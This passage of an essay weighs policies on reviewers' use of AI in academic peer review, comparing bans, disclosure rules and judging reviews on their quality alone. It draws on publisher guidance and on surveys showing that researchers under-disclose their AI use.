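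The guidance also lists four checks to make before using AI: impact and oversight, policies and governance, permitted inputs, and verification. A reviewer who wants a chatbot to examine the painkiller trial's statistics would presumably ask how much a wrong answer would matter, whether the journal allows it, whether she may enter the data, and whether she could confirm the result. If any check fails, Frontiers advises her to keep to low-impact tasks or not use AI. At most journals, the limits on inputs would rule out an ordinary chatbot.

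Frontiers presents its guidance as an alternative to lists of what reviewers may and may not do. But its rule on outside tools for its own reviewers is such a list, with one permitted tool. The researchers' part of the guidance, *High-impact AI* (2026), adds prompts that readers can copy. Frontiers calls it a living document and scheduled the first review for October 2026.

In June the company used the subtitle of *AI in research* (2026) to urge the research community to stop treating every AI-related issue as misconduct. Four days later, Vicario (2026) applied the idea to reviewers in *Now is the time for AI in peer review*. Vicario argues that publishers already rely on AI to find manipulated images, plagiarism and signs of paper mills, so forbidding reviewers similar help is inconsistent. Vicario adds that reviewers use AI anyway, and a ban only makes them hide it.

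Vicario wants the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on ethical problems, to lead work on shared rules. Under these rules, reviewers would disclose their AI use, face no penalty for using it responsibly, and remain fully accountable for their reports. They would not upload manuscripts to insecure tools, and editors could see and audit how reviewers had used AI. AI could help with summaries, language and structure, but could not replace a person's judgement of novelty, significance or rigour. This proposal is more cautious than the whitepaper's foreword, in which Markram hoped reviewers would use AI for deeper work on methods.

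The comparison with publishers' own tools is the weaker half of the argument. A plagiarism check runs on a system the publisher controls and looks only for copied text, whereas a reviewer's chatbot may send the manuscript outside that system and return an opinion on the whole paper. The point about hidden use has better support, since many ICML reviewers ignored a ban they had agreed to. But the ban also reduced the amount of AI text in reviews, so its effect was not only to make reviewers hide their AI use.

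Others take undeclared use more seriously. *Undeclared AI-assisted academic writing as a form of research misconduct* argues that authors must explain precisely how AI contributed to their ideas or analysis, and that concealing that contribution misrepresents the research. Similarly, a reviewer who submits a chatbot's assessment as their own misleads the editor, who asked for a specialist's opinion.

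The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Frontiers doesn't defend concealment, and it treats sharing a manuscript with an outside tool as a breach of the authors' rights. They differ more over what an editor should assume when a declaration is missing. Advice from a COPE forum, reported in The Scholarly Kitchen's *From detection to disclosure* (2025), is a workable compromise for manuscripts. The editor asks the authors in neutral terms whether they used AI and lets them correct the declaration. The editor does not reject a paper on suspicion alone, and contacts an institution only with evidence of misconduct. Editors could handle suspected AI use in a review the same way.

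### Bans, disclosure or judging the review alone

In its older wording, Elsevier justified its ban on the grounds that critical thinking and original assessment were outside the technology's scope. That is harder to defend now, given how well AI reviews did at AAAI-26 and in King and Worthington's comparison. Kersjes (2025), in *Peer review in the age of AI*, makes a more durable argument that peer review should remain a human endeavour. Kersjes, who works on research integrity at Springer Nature, doubts that AI can grasp a study's significance within its field, weigh its moral implications or guide authors tactfully, but accepts that it can support reviewers.

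A ban also protects the independence of reviews. If three reviewers ask the same chatbot about a paper's weaknesses, the editor may get the same opinion from all of them. A ban is at least easy to understand, because nobody has to distinguish polishing from rewriting.

Editors can rarely tell who has broken a ban on AI, so reviewers who obey it give up help that others can usually use without being caught. Relying on trust is less convincing when the tool is already open in the reviewer's browser and saves an hour, although a publisher can argue that most rules in peer review depend on trust, including the rule against showing a manuscript to a colleague.

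When journals permit some uses of AI and require disclosure, editors learn about uses that reviewers would hide under a ban. An editor who knows that a chatbot suggested an objection can check it more carefully. PREreview argues more broadly that readers should know whether a person or a machine wrote a review, whatever its quality, so that they can decide how far to trust it.

Under any disclosure rule, editors learn mainly about the reviewers who have little to hide, and PREreview's own rules illustrate the problem. The platform wants to make AI use clear "without being punitive", yet a review with declared AI use carries a prominent label and does not appear in the reviewer's ORCID record, the online profile that credits researchers with their work. A reviewer can keep that credit by concealing AI use, unless PREreview investigates.

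Judging only the review would remove that incentive. The *Times Higher Education* article proposes that academics ask what intellectual work someone remains accountable for, rather than whether they used AI, although it would keep a short declaration where relevant. ICLR's organisers came close to this approach when they declined to punish reviewers whose judgements were sound. An editor who follows it needs no AI detector and can reject a careless review whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

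But a review's quality is hard to judge from its text alone. A false objection can look as convincing as a true one until someone checks the paper, which is what the editor recruited the reviewer to do. The text also doesn't show whether the reviewer uploaded the manuscript to a public chatbot, so journals would still need a confidentiality rule. And if only the output matters, it isn't clear why a journal should ask a busy volunteer to operate the chatbot. Another commenter on Vicario's article argued that journals should run any useful AI review themselves before calling on scarce volunteers.

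### Do people disclose AI use when journals ask?

The best recent evidence on disclosure concerns authors. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) describes a survey of more than 2,600 researchers that Oxford University Press released in September 2026. Respondents strongly supported disclosure, but 74% were unclear about what they should disclose, 44% feared that disclosure would make others think less of their work, and only 36% kept records of their AI use. One respondent admitted, "I tend to make sure my AI use is undetectable".

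Nearly half of journal authors do not fully disclose their AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers 'not fully disclosing' AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). Some may never have had an obvious place to disclose it. In Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026), 42% of 1,119 people who had published an article in the previous year said the journal had asked whether they used AI, 40% said it had not, and 18% were unsure. Among those who had applied for grants, 61% reported not being asked. Even if every author answered honestly when asked, journals would miss any AI use by at least 40% of authors unless those authors volunteered it.

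However, asking authors to disclose AI use does not ensure that they do. Researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). Only 76 papers, about 0.1%, disclosed the use of AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had clear rules on disclosure. Among papers that the researchers suspected of containing AI writing, about one in 40 disclosed it. That ratio depends on how well the researchers identified AI text, and some authors who disclosed nothing may have used AI only for light editing that their journal exempted. Neither problem seems large enough to mean that compliance was good.

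Unclear thresholds explain part of this. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why authors aren't disclosing AI use* (2026) asks whether researchers must now disclose a search with Google Scholar Labs but not one with ordinary Google Scholar, and notes that people may use the AI built into Microsoft's software without realising it. Bradford, in *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use*, reports one critic's proposal that publishers abolish vague exemptions such as "light editing". But PREreview exempts occasional polishing so that readers don't hold a declaration against reviewers who speak English as a second language. Removing that exemption would expose more of those reviewers to the stigma that 44% of OUP's respondents feared.

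Vicario's article is a small example of that stigma. It ended with a note that Claude had helped polish the text and that all the ideas were human. Two readers still wondered in the comments whether an LLM had written it, and an editor of the blog explained that colleagues had watched it go through several rounds of revision.

The declarations that journals receive may mostly concern harmless uses. In a *BMJ* survey described by Kersjes, 87% of authors who had disclosed AI use had used it to improve their writing (the match with Frontiers' 87% is a coincidence). This is partly to be expected from honest authors, since polishing is common, but polishing is also the easiest use to admit.

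Reviewers might behave differently from authors. They are usually anonymous to the public, so declaring AI use harms their reputation less, although the editor who may invite them again knows who they are. They also face less scrutiny, because most journals never publish their reports, so outsiders can't search them for AI text.

Publishers with their own review assistants could test whether reviewers declare their AI use. If Frontiers' system records who opens the Review Guide, the company could compare those records with the declarations in its questionnaire and publish the share of users who declared using it. The comparison would miss reviewers who used an outside chatbot, and they have more reason not to declare it.
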